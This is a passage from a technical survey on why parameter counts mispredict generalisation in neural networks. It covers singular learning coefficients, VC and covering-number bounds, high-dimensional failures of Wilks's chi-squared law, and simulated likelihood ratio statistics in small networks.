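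Watanabe tested WAIC on models with one to six hidden units. The theoretical errors match a linear network with six inputs, six outputs, a true map of rank three and 500 examples. With six hidden units, such a network has 72 weights, so dividing half the parameter count by the number of examples would give a predicted error of 0.072. The theory predicts 0.034, the measured error was 0.035, and WAIC averaged 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.010. With one or two hidden units, the network could not represent the true map and the error was far larger, but WAIC was still close to it, at 6.214 against a measured 6.215 for one unit and 2.99 against 3.01 for two.

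These networks are small enough that their posteriors can be sampled accurately. The main obstacle to computing WAIC for a large network is drawing representative weight settings from the posterior.

### When the truth is only close to a singularity

The low coefficients above assume that the truth lies exactly on a singularity, which real data rarely satisfy. Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, studied what happens nearby. Their model is

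y = a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) + ε,

where the e_j are fixed, uncorrelated functions with mean square one. It represents the same functions as a linear regression with N coefficients w_j = ab_j, so the effective count under maximum likelihood is N.

In Bayesian learning, the two models have different effective counts. If the true function is zero and N is at least two, the effective count of the layered model is 1 for every N, because the function is nearly zero whenever a is small. An ordinary smooth prior on a and b therefore amounts to a prior on w with a sharp peak at zero. The lower error comes from this peak, so it should depend on how far the true w is from zero.

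Watanabe and Amari place the true w at distance r/√n from zero, where r measures its size relative to the estimation noise. As r grows, the effective count rises from 1 and approaches N. In the numerical results of the conference version, *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, the count exceeds N for N = 2 once r is above 2.8, and for N = 3 when r is between 3.8 and 6.8. The peak in the prior pulls estimates towards zero, which reduces their variance but biases them when the truth is elsewhere. For N ≥ 4, the reduction in variance outweighs the bias at every distance in this model, so the count stays below N.

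For large r the effective count is approximately N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/r². With N = 6 and r = 10 this is 5.85, which is 2.5% below the regression count. If the true w is fixed and nonzero, r grows like √n and the reduction disappears. The singularity therefore affects the count when the true w is near zero, but this does not justify using the coefficient for a true w of zero at every sample size.

In a larger network, different singularities can matter at different sample sizes. In the 2026 paper, Watanabe describes how the posterior can move abruptly from one to another as data accumulate. Suppose that representing the true function requires the second unit of the seven-parameter tanh network, but that leaving this unit out raises the expected loss by only 0.001 nats per example. Using both units raises the coefficient from 5/2 to 7/2, which adds log n to the free energy. If we ignore the slower-growing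 terms, the posterior stays mostly near the one-unit function until 0.001n exceeds log n, at about 9,100 examples. Until then, the second unit is effectively spare, even though the true function requires it.

### A single trained network instead of an average

The theorem about λ/n assumes that predictions are averaged over a posterior, so it does not cover the usual practice of training one network by gradient descent. In the linear network with one hidden unit and a true map of zero, the maximum likelihood fit has an expected error of about 15.8/n, whereas λ/n is 5/n. Therefore no theorem can guarantee an error of λ/n for every method of choosing a single weight setting.

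λ may still control the error of a single network more loosely. The relevant quantity is the local learning coefficient λ(θ*), which is the volume exponent in a small neighbourhood of one weight setting θ*. *The Local Learning Coefficient (2023)* proposes it as a complexity measure for individual trained networks. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved two theorems about it in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*.

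The first theorem concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. If the loss is analytic and θ* is a local minimum of the expected loss, then

rank of the Hessian at θ* ≤ 2λ(θ*).

For the proof, let r now be the rank. A change of coordinates turns the excess loss into u₁² + … + u_r² plus a non-negative function of the remaining coordinates. That function can only make the near-optimal region smaller. Each of the first r coordinates contributes ½ to the exponent, so λ(θ*) is at least r/2, with equality when all the other directions are flat. At the duplicates in the tanh network, the rank is 4 and 2λ is 5, because the two fourth-power directions add to λ but not to the rank.

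Weight settings that compute the same function can have different local coefficients. One of Muta and Imaizumi's examples is a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and a true map of rank one. λ is 7 if the spare hidden unit has zero incoming weights and nonzero outgoing weights, and 10.5 if the incoming weights are nonzero and the outgoing weights are zero, because the data constrain more weights to be close to zero in the second case. As n grows, the posterior increasingly favours the first kind of setting, although both kinds make the same predictions.

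Their second theorem is about a covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every function in a given set is within distance τ of one of them. Here the set contains the loss functions of all weight settings within distance δ of a global minimum θ₀ of the expected loss, and the model must be able to reach the lowest possible expected loss. For small enough δ, the covering number is at most

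(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ(θ₀)), for every τ > ρ,

where L is a constant and ρ is proportional to δ². The parameter count does not appear explicitly. It follows that if a trained network lies within δ of θ₀, then with high probability its expected loss is at most its training loss plus

96 √(2λ(θ₀)LB/n) + C′δ² + η,

where B is an upper bound on the loss, C′ is a constant, and the probability of failure is at most exp(−nη²/(2B²)).

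The theorem covers any training method, including gradient descent, but only partly answers the objection. It assumes that training ends near a global minimum of the expected loss, and does not show that gradient descent gets there or tends to reach minima with a small λ. The term C′δ² does not shrink with n unless the neighbourhood does. The constants are also large. With λ = 5 and L = B = 1, the square-root term is 9.6 for 1,000 examples, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about nine million examples.

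The proof also leaves unclear whether λ is the right measure here. Muta and Imaizumi first bound the covering number with the Hessian rank as the exponent, and then replace the rank by 2λ. Since 2λ is never smaller than the rank, the rank gives a bound at least as good. The result shows that λ is a valid upper limit on local complexity, but not that the extra information in λ improves the prediction.

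The experiments support the rank inequality in linear networks with known coefficients. In networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, estimates of 2λ roughly bounded the number of large Hessian eigenvalues from above. The results for ReLU networks, to which the theorem does not apply, did not clearly support the inequality.

### Does a small coefficient explain generalisation?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, regards gradient descent as similar enough to Bayesian sampling that the difference between them is not the main problem. Skalse's more serious objection is that a function with a small λ need not be simple, or one that people would expect to predict well. The coefficient depends on how a model's weights encode a function, so an artificial encoding can give an implausible function a small λ.

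Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 weights. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. A product of weights contributes ½ to λ whether its true value is zero or not, so every polynomial in the family has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 if the true polynomial is the constant 1 and 7 if it is x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. This contradicts Skalse's argument that the model prefers complicated polynomials because their weights can vary in more directions.

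The general point is still correct, and the one-weight model f(x) = (1 − θ³)x² proves it. The function x² corresponds to θ = 0, where K grows like θ⁶, so λ = 1/6. The zero function corresponds to θ = 1, where K grows like (θ − 1)², so λ = ½. The coefficient is therefore smaller for x² than for the zero function, and nothing in the theory rules out such encodings.

Daniel Murfet replied to Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how a model can generalise at all when it has far too many parameters by the standard of BIC. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about large-sample limits and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory is far from answering this question, and Skalse confirmed that this was exactly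 the criticism.

Skalse's explanation is that random weights in a neural network are far more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that training resembles sampling from the weights that fit the data. Skalse concludes that λ is unnecessary once we assume this preference for simple functions. Murfet considers it progress to have reduced the second question to why λ, ν and the lowest achievable loss are small for networks on natural data. The exact coefficients cannot settle that yet, because they are for true functions such as zero and low-rank linear maps, which are much simpler than the functions practical networks learn.

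## Parameter counts without the chi-squared limit: worst-case bounds and many parameters per example

Some guarantees in learning theory depend on the parameter count but require neither identifiability nor a chi-squared limit. They still hold when a network has a spare hidden unit, but they are usually far too loose for large networks. The classical formulas can also fail in a regular model if the number of parameters is not small compared with the number of examples. Both problems are easy to mistake for a failure of identifiability.

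### Bounds that count labellings

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a network with a yes-or-no output is the size of the largest set of inputs that the network can label in every possible way. Let Π(n) be the largest number of different labellings that the network can give to n inputs. A standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every weight setting has a generalisation gap (here in the proportion of misclassified examples) of at most

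√(2 ln Π(n)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This holds for every n and every data distribution, even if the network cannot represent the truth. Weight settings that compute the same function give the same labelling, so redundancy does not add to the number of labellings counted.

For n fixed inputs, the outputs of a ReLU network are piecewise polynomial functions of its weights. The surfaces where an output or a hidden unit changes sign divide weight space into cells, and all the weights in a cell give the inputs the same labels. For a given architecture, the number of cells grows only like a power of n, and the exponent is roughly the parameter count d times the number of layers.

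*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) proved an early result of this kind for networks of N units that output 0 or 1. If the network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of the training examples, it will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of new ones, provided n is at least of order (d/ε) log(N/ε). *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) showed that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with L layers of weights is between c dL log(d/L) and C dL log d for some constants c and C. Depth therefore raises the VC dimension at a given parameter count, whereas extra layers in a linear network can lower the learning coefficient λ.

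Their upper bound has explicit constants. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU units and one output, which has 78,601 parameters, the bound on the VC dimension is about 2.1 million. With n = 60,000 training images, the bound cannot rule out that the network can produce all 2ⁿ labellings. The first term of the gap bound is then √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. With their bound on Π(n), the guaranteed gap falls to 0.1 only at about 400 million examples, or about 5,000 per parameter.

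Covering-number bounds work in a similar way for losses that are not just right or wrong. Suppose that the loss and the weights are bounded, with the loss between 0 and 1 and every weight between −1 and 1. Suppose also that moving every weight by at most s changes the loss by at most Ks. A grid of at most (1 + K/τ)^d weight settings then contains a close substitute for every setting, with a loss within τ on every example. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the whole grid bounds the gap by

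2τ + √((d ln(1 + K/τ) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The seven-parameter tanh network with a spare unit meets these conditions with K = 14, if its inputs also lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is the squared error capped at 1. With a million examples, τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, its gap is below 0.008. The model is singular, but the bound is still valid and even useful. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, however, the bound is about 6.8 even with K = 1 and τ = 0.01. (Muta and Imaizumi's covering bound replaces d with 2λ, but only near a minimum of the expected loss.)

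### Why worst-case bounds need more than the architecture

The VC bounds are close to the smallest possible, because Bartlett, Harvey and their colleagues construct networks whose VC dimension nearly reaches them. One of these is a ReLU network with 1,322 parameters and 53 layers that can label a certain set of 10,000 inputs in every possible way. It stores ten labels in each of 1,000 weights, as the digits of a binary number. The input selects a weight and a digit, and the later layers extract that digit.

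Suppose we assign the 10,000 labels by coin flips and train this network on 5,000 examples drawn at random from the set. At least half of the inputs remain unseen, and no training method can predict their labels better than chance. The expected error over the whole set is therefore at least 25%, although some weight setting labels every input correctly. A better guarantee needs an assumption about the data or information about the trained weights.

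Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, used the size of the weights. The result concerns networks of sigmoid units in which the absolute values of the weights belonging to each unit add up to at most A. Bartlett (1996), the conference version, gives the rate. With N inputs and l layers, the misclassification probability exceeds an error estimate closely related to the squared training error by at most about

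(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) √((log N)/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where c is a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear, so a very wide network can have a small bound if training keeps its weights small. But widening a network without shrinking its typical weight raises A, and the bound is sensitive to A. Doubling A multiplies it by 8 for two layers and by 32,768 for five.

A newer bound depends on the features that a network has learned. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, consider fully connected networks with layer widths h₀, h₁, …, h_L. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the gap by the square root of

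(1/n) Σ (h_l + h_(l−1)) r_(l−1),

where r_(l−1) is the effective rank of the features entering layer l, roughly the number of directions in which those features vary appreciably. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If its input features vary in only ten directions, it contributes 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 to the sum.

With 50,000 examples, this layer's contribution alone makes the bound 0.63 before constants, so the guarantee is still weak, though much better than a parameter count gives. The bound is also difficult to compute, because the version that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions uses features on the unknown data distribution as well as on the training set. Using training features alone requires a further condition, and they leave open how to verify it.

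### Linear regression with two examples per parameter

The classical proof keeps d fixed while n grows. Linear regression shows what can go wrong when d is a sizeable fraction of n, even without any singularity. Let

y = θ₀ᵀx + ε,

where x has d = 100 independent standard normal components, the Gaussian noise has a known variance σ², and there are n = 200 examples. This model is identifiable and regular.

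Least squares fits the part of the noise vector that lies in the 100-dimensional column space of the input matrix. The likelihood ratio statistic W is the squared length of that part divided by σ², so its distribution is exactly chi-squared with 100 degrees of freedom. The classical formula predicts an expected gap of d/n = 0.5 nats, or 1.0σ² in squared error, since one nat corresponds to 2σ².

The expected training error is (1 − d/n)σ² = 0.5σ², as the classical theory predicts. The expected error on new inputs is

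σ² (1 + d/(n − d − 1)) = 2.01σ²,

so the true gap is 1.51σ². The same calculation for other values of d, still with 200 examples, gives the following errors in units of σ²:

| Parameters d | Training error | Error on new data | Gap | Gap predicted by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 4.06 | 3.81 | 1.50 |
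| 190 | 0.05 | 22.11 | 22.06 | 1.90 |

The chi-squared law is exact in every row, but the step from W to the error on new data fails. The classical argument uses the same matrix G for the curvature of the training loss and of the expected loss. With 200 examples and 100 parameters, the two curvatures differ a lot. The eigenvalues of the inputs' true covariance matrix all equal one, while those of the sample covariance matrix range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The fit is very uncertain in directions where the training inputs happen to vary little, and new inputs vary just as much in those directions as in any other. The expected loss relative to the truth is therefore 0.505 nats on new data, about twice the training gain of 0.25. If we kept the training inputs and drew only new noise, the gap would be exactly 1.0σ².

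If d stays fixed while n grows, d/(n − d − 1) approaches d/n and the classical formula becomes accurate. If d grows with n so that d/n stays at one half, the gap approaches 1.5σ² and the formula remains inaccurate however large n becomes.

### Unknown noise variance

When the noise variance must also be estimated, the chi-squared law becomes inaccurate. The statistic for testing all d coefficients is n ln(1 + A/B), where A and B are independent chi-squared variables with d and n − d degrees of freedom. For d = 100 and n = 200, its mean is about 140, and a chi-squared test at the 5% level would reject the true coefficients about 77% of the time. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) attributes the error to omitting the denominator B, which represents the residual noise. The F-test includes B and is exact at every n.

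The same distribution arises when testing the mean of d normal variables with an unknown covariance matrix. *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2020) proves that the chi-squared approximation for that test becomes accurate if and only if d/n^(2/3) tends to zero. A fixed number of examples per parameter is therefore not enough. With ten examples per coefficient, a nominal 5% test rejects a true hypothesis about 7% of the time for 10 coefficients, 11% for 100 and 32% for 1,000.

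The threshold depends on the model. For tests of the covariance matrix of p variables, which has about p²/2 parameters, He and colleagues show that p/√n must tend to zero. This means the number of parameters must be small compared with n.

### More parameters than examples

Suppose the linear regression now has 400 parameters but still only 200 examples. The model remains identifiable, since different coefficient vectors make different predictions for almost every new input, but infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly. The statistic W is the squared length of the whole noise vector divided by σ², so it has 200 degrees of freedom rather than 400, and adding parameters cannot increase it.

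Every perfect fit has zero training error, but the error on new data varies between fits. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest coefficient vector that fits. If θ₀ has length σ, so that signal and noise are equally strong, the expected error of this solution is about 2.5σ². Adding a vector of length 10σ that is orthogonal to all the training inputs leaves the fit perfect but raises the error on new data by about 100σ². Both solutions have the same d and W, so we can't predict the gap from either number. If d increases further, the error of the shortest solution can fall, which is a simple case of double descent.

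In other models, the likelihood ratio can be undefined. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) notes that this happens for a normal covariance matrix when there are at least as many variables as examples, because the ratio contains the logarithm of a determinant that is then zero.

### Logistic regression: a rescaled chi-squared

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label by applying the logistic sigmoid to θᵀx. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) studied this model with Gaussian inputs and labels set by coin flips. They let d/n approach a constant κ below one half and tested whether a fixed number k of the coefficients are zero. Under these conditions, the likelihood ratio statistic converges to α(κ) times a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. The factor α(κ) exceeds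 one whenever κ is positive, and is about 1.5 for κ = 0.3.

The proof involves two numbers, τ² and b. For independent inputs of variance one, an estimated coefficient multiplied by √d is approximately normal with variance τ². The statistic for dropping that coefficient is approximately its square times d/b, where b measures the inverse curvature of the log-likelihood at the fit. Together these give α = τ²/b. In the classical limit both numbers are close to 4κ, so the factor is one. As κ grows, the variance of the estimates increases faster than b. For each κ, the two numbers solve the equations

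κτ² = E[Ψ(τZ)²] and κ = E[Ψ′(τZ)],

where Z is standard normal, Ψ(z) = z − x, and x is the number that minimises b ln(1 + eˣ) + ½(x − z)².

In simulations with 4,000 examples and 1,200 parameters, 11.1% of the classical p-values fell below 5%, and 0.75% fell below 0.1%. The Bartlett correction, a standard small-sample adjustment that divides the statistic by an estimate of its mean, lowered the 11.1% only to 7.0%. The rescaled law gave 5.01%. It also worked well with 200 examples and 60 parameters, and with random signs as inputs instead of Gaussian values.

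*A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) extended the result to labels that depend on the inputs. The factor then depends on κ and on the signal strength, measured by the variance of θ₀ᵀx. With a variance of 5 and ten examples per parameter, the paper's values give a factor of about 1.17, and the estimated coefficients are on average 17% too large. With five examples per parameter, the coefficients are 50% too large, and 10.8% of the classical p-values fall below 5%.

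The error can be much worse. *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (2025) tests whether adding 18 gene-expression measurements improves the predictions of a multi-category logistic model that already uses three others. In 400 data sets simulated so that the 18 measurements added nothing, the chi-squared test at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis 40% of the time.

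If labels are fair coin flips and κ is above one half, a hyperplane almost always separates the two classes perfectly. The likelihood then has no maximum at finite coefficients, because the probability of the training labels approaches one as the coefficients of a separating hyperplane are scaled up. Under the true model, each label has probability one half, so W for all the coefficients is 2n ln 2, or 5,545 for 4,000 examples. The chi-squared mean equals the number of parameters, so W is more than twice the mean with 2,400 parameters and little more than half the mean with 10,000.

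### Results from 2026 on the full statistic

Sur and colleagues test a fixed number of coefficients, but the training gain in the generalisation argument involves all d. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) analyse the likelihood ratio for all d coefficients in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*. With Gaussian inputs and coin-flip labels, they prove that its distribution approaches the chi-squared law if and only if d^(3/2)/n tends to zero.

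The power 3/2 comes from comparing the shift in the mean of W with the standard deviation of W. The leading correction to the quadratic approximation adds about d²/(2n) to the mean, and the standard deviation is about √(2d). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, the mean is too high by about 50 and the standard deviation is 141, so a nominal 5% test rejects about 10% of the time. For a single coefficient, the correction factor is about 1.01. Whether there are enough examples per parameter therefore depends on how many coefficients are tested.

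They also prove a bound that holds for all inputs, all true coefficients and every n ≥ d. It starts from the mean of exp(W/2), which is a sum over all possible labellings of the training inputs. Each term is the labelling's true probability times the ratio of its highest probability under the model to its true probability. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the highest probabilities. Chardon and colleagues bound this sum by a count of the labellings that hyperplanes can produce, as in VC theory, and obtain at most (en/d)^d. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

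W ≤ 2d ln(en/d) + 2 ln(1/δ).

For d = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 118, compared with 18.3 for the chi-squared law. The logarithm cannot be removed in general, because for every d ≥ 3 there are inputs and true coefficients for which W reaches the order of d log(en/d). These include cases with nearly certain labels, where the log-likelihood has very little curvature. The examples do not contradict Wilks's theorem, because their true coefficients change with n. Since logistic regression is identifiable whenever the inputs span the whole space, growth with log n does not by itself show that a model has spare units. With Gaussian inputs, the logarithm disappears and the upper percentiles of W are at most of order d + ln(1/δ) for any true coefficients.

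In *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, Sterzinger (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the fit towards a prior guess, so that the estimate exists for any κ between 0 and 1, even when the classes are separable. Sterzinger derives the estimate's limiting behaviour and identifies a candidate factor for rescaling the penalised likelihood ratio, but part of the proof for the ratio is missing. These results don't carry over directly to networks with hidden layers, because the loss is a convex function of the weights in logistic regression but generally not in such networks.

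### Which arguments each failure defeats

| Situation | Chi-squared law for W | AIC's gap of d/n | BIC | VC and covering bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spare units, n much larger than d | not justified | not justified | not justified | valid, sometimes useful |
| regular model, d comparable to n | depends on the model | wrong in linear regression | not justified | valid, usually too loose |
| d larger than n | fails | fails | not justified | valid, usually too loose |

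BIC appears in the second row because its derivation drops terms that grow with d but not with n. With 100 parameters and 200 examples, one of the dropped terms, (d/2) log 2π, is 92, while the penalty, (d/2) log n, is 265.

In the regression example, the parameter count still gives the correct gap, without any knowledge of θ₀, if 2d/n is replaced with d/n + d/(n − d − 1). With spare units, no formula using only d and n can be correct, because the gap depends on the true function. Once d exceeds n, the gap also depends on which perfect fit the training method selects.

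Adding data while keeping the model fixed distinguishes the first two situations. In the regression with 100 parameters, the true gap is 51% larger than the classical prediction at 200 examples but only 3% larger at 2,000. In the linear network with a spare hidden unit, more data does not bring the mean of W closer to the parameter count. A deep network with more weights than examples may have both problems, so a poor prediction from its parameter count is not in itself evidence that a lack of identifiability is the cause.

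## Simulations: likelihood ratios measured in small networks

A simulation can directly measure how much noise a network fits. A researcher generates outcomes unrelated to the inputs, trains a network on them, records the likelihood ratio statistic, and repeats this for many data sets. The true function is a constant, so the network needs no hidden units to represent it.

Landsittel, Singh and colleagues (2002), in *Null Distribution Of The Likelihood Ratio Statistic For Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, measured the likelihood ratio in networks with 2, 5 or 10 logistic hidden units and a logistic output. Each data set had 2,000 examples, with two to five inputs and outcomes set by fair coin flips. The inputs were either all binary or all normally distributed, and the first two were correlated. Training minimised the negative log-likelihood plus a weight decay penalty, λ times the sum of squared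 weights, with λ = 0.01.

A network with p inputs and H hidden units has d = (p + 2)H + 1 parameters. The statistic compares the fitted network with the best-fitting constant, which has one parameter, so classical theory predicts a mean of d − 1.

| Inputs p | Hidden units H | Parameter count d | Mean statistic, binary inputs | Mean statistic, normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
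| 2 | 5 | 21 | 2.8 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 41 | 2.8 | 39.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 26 | 6.2 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 51 | 6.3 | 69.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 10.5 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 13.7 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 61 | 13.8 | 100.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 15.6 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 36 | 27.4 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 71 | 28.8 | 128.5 |

With two binary inputs, the likelihood ratio averages 2.8 for networks with 9, 21 and 41 parameters alike. Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so a network can fit at most four probabilities. The fitted constant accounts for one of them, which leaves three degrees of freedom. With p binary inputs, the maximum is 2ᵖ − 1, or 31 for five inputs.

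The largest network's mean likelihood ratio is 28.8 instead of 31. Correlation between the inputs cannot explain the gap, because the upper limit stays at 31 as long as every combination of inputs occurs often enough. The fits must therefore have fallen short of the maximum likelihood. Weight decay pulls them away from it, and Landsittel and colleagues trained each network from a single random start, which may reach only a local maximum. When they used many starts in a separate report, the mean for two binary inputs was 3.0, although a difference of 0.2 could also be chance.

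Normal inputs remove this ceiling because every example has its own input values. The same 71-parameter network then averages 128.5, above the classical 70. No formula based on the architecture alone can give both 28.8 and 128.5. The good agreement for two normal inputs, where the classical values are 8, 20 and 40, depends on the choice of λ.

### Where the chi-squared shape held

The statistic could still follow a chi-squared distribution with some other number of degrees of freedom. To check this, Landsittel and colleagues set the degrees of freedom equal to the statistic's simulated mean and counted how often the statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of that distribution. The average rate was 6.0% for binary inputs and 3.6% for normal inputs, compared with the expected 5%, so the chi-squared shape was roughly right.

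With normally distributed inputs, the chi-squared approximation failed for nested tests, which compare a network using all five inputs with one using fewer. A nominal 5% test rejected the smaller network 14.6% of the time on average, and about 20% of the time when the networks differed by a single input. With binary inputs, the average was 6.9%.

The variances help to explain the failure. With two hidden units and normal inputs, the statistic has variance 49.6 for five inputs and 31.0 for four. In a regular model, the larger model fits all the noise that the smaller one fits, so the difference between the two statistics would have variance 49.6 − 31.0 = 18.6. In the simulations it was 56.6, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between the statistics, compared with 0.8 in a regular model.

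Spare units could cause the excess variance, because an extra input may change which direction fits the noise best. Fitting the two networks by separate local searches could also cause it, and can even leave the larger network with the lower likelihood. Raising λ to 0.1 reduced the variance from 56.6 to 21.3 while the mean hardly changed, which suggests that unstable fits caused much of the excess. The average rejection rate was still 10%.

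### Up to ten inputs

*Estimating Model Complexity of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Landsittel, 2009) extended the simulations to ten independent inputs, with 500 data sets for each setting. With four binary inputs, the likelihood ratio averaged 14.9 for networks with 31 parameters and 15.0 for those with 61, close to the ceiling of 15. With ten binary inputs, the ceiling is 1,023, and the likelihood ratio averaged 257.5 for a network with 121 parameters. The parameter count therefore overestimates the average likelihood ratio when the inputs have few combinations and underestimates it when they have many.

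For normal inputs, Landsittel found that the mean is roughly H(3p − 1). Each hidden unit therefore contributes about 3p − 1 degrees of freedom but has only p + 2 parameters of its own. With ten inputs and ten hidden units, the formula gives 290, close to the simulated mean of 299.5 and well above the parameter count of 121. The formula summarises results for one sample size and one value of λ, and it has no derivation. Relying on such fits is risky. For five binary inputs, a similar formula predicts that the degrees of freedom fall from 24.6 with three hidden units to 23.4 with four, but the simulated mean rises from 23.8 to 28.7.

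When the inputs were a mix of binary and normal variables, the likelihood ratio no longer followed a chi-squared distribution. Landsittel reports more variability than a chi-squared distribution would have, yet the statistic exceeded the 95th percentile only about 2% of the time. The extra variability must therefore come from unusually low values, which would be expected if some optimisation runs stalled. Landsittel also attributes the problem to the optimisation, and gives no formula for these cases.

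Landsittel suggests using the simulated mean in place of d in AIC or BIC, arguing that it penalises a network only for fitting structure that isn't there. But how much noise a maximum likelihood fit absorbs depends on the true function. If the task needed all ten units of the 121-parameter network, the mean of W would approach 121 in large samples, and a penalty based on 299.5 would be about two and a half times too large.

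### Generalised degrees of freedom and cross-validation

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, compared the mean statistic with two other effective counts, using 200 examples and outcomes that equal one with probability 0.3.

The generalised degrees of freedom, which Ye introduced in 1998, measure how strongly the fitted values follow the training outcomes. They are the sum, over all examples, of the rate at which an example's expected fitted value changes with the mean of its own outcome. This sum is d in linear regression and n for a model that reproduces every outcome. With Gaussian noise of variance one, the sum divided by n is the expected generalisation gap for new outcomes at the same inputs. In the theory of maximum likelihood with spare units, the sum equals the mean of W. If the best direction has the shape h and the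 fit lies a distance U/√n along it, the sum of noise times fitted departure is (U/√n) Σεh = U².

A binary outcome cannot change slightly, so Zhou and Landsittel flip 20 of the 200 labels at a time and retrain. After many rounds, they regress each example's fitted probability on its label and add up the slopes.

The cross-validated count is the log-likelihood on the training data minus the total log-likelihood of held-out examples in ten-fold cross-validation. Divided by n, it estimates the generalisation gap itself, for networks trained on nine-tenths of the data. The following results are for ten hidden units and normal inputs unrelated to the outcomes:

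| Inputs | Parameter count d | Weight decay λ | Mean statistic | Generalised degrees of freedom | Cross-validated count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 0.01 | 47.0 | 39.1 | 57.4 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.05 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 101 | 0.01 | 219.2 | 178.4 | 403.6 |
| 8 | 101 | 0.05 | 188.5 | 143.3 | 223.9 |
| 8 | 101 | 0.1 | 156.8 | 116.4 | 149.1 |

In the network with two inputs, stronger weight decay lowers the mean statistic from 47.0 to 7.1 without changing the parameter count. It also limits the size of the weights more tightly. A constant prediction needs hardly any weights, so its penalty is close to zero. If the trained network has a lower penalised loss than the constant, λ times its sum of squared weights can be at most about half the statistic. For λ = 0.1 and a statistic of 7.1, the sum is at most about 36, so no weight can exceed about 6.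 For λ = 0.01 and a statistic of 47, no weight can exceed about 48. Weight decay therefore has much the same effect as the bounds on weights in Rynkiewicz's theorems.

The 101-parameter network nearly fits every label. A perfect fit has log-likelihood zero, so the statistic would be twice the constant model's total loss, 2 × 200 × 0.611 ≈ 244, and the observed mean of 219 is 90% of this. The generalised degrees of freedom are also near their perfect-fit value of 200. The cross-validated count has no such upper limit, because the loss on a held-out example can be arbitrarily large. It implies a gap of about 2.0 nats per example, compared with 0.5 from d/n and 1.1 from the mean statistic divided by n. This network has both spare units and only two examples per parameter, so the simulation cannot separate their effects.

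Zhou and Landsittel recommend the generalised degrees of freedom because these measures vary less between simulations and do not depend on a correct likelihood. But a stable measure can still predict the gap poorly. In their analysis of 189 births, a network with all eight predictors, ten hidden units and λ = 0.01 has 125 generalised degrees of freedom and a cross-validated count of 270. Its held-out loss is 1.55 nats per birth, much worse than the 0.62 of a constant prediction. A network with two selected predictors beats the constant prediction, and its two counts nearly agree, at 9.3 and 8.8.

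The simulations also compared unrelated outcomes with outcomes generated by a network with random weights. For a 121-parameter network and 200 examples, a real relationship lowered the cross-validated count by 224 and barely affected the generalised degrees of freedom. With 1,000 examples, it raised the cross-validated count by 58 and the generalised degrees of freedom by 102. The effect of the true function on the effective count therefore depends on both the measure and the sample size.

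### Tuning a network until the law holds

Particle physicists use the same statistic to search collision data for departures from a reference model. *Learning Multivariate New Physics* (2019) cites Wilks's theorem for a chi-squared law with as many degrees of freedom as the network has parameters, and caps the absolute value of every weight. *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (2021) tests caps between 1 and 100 on a network with 13 parameters. A cap of 9 reproduces the chi-squared law with 13 degrees of freedom quite accurately. Very small caps lower the statistic, and large ones raise it slightly.

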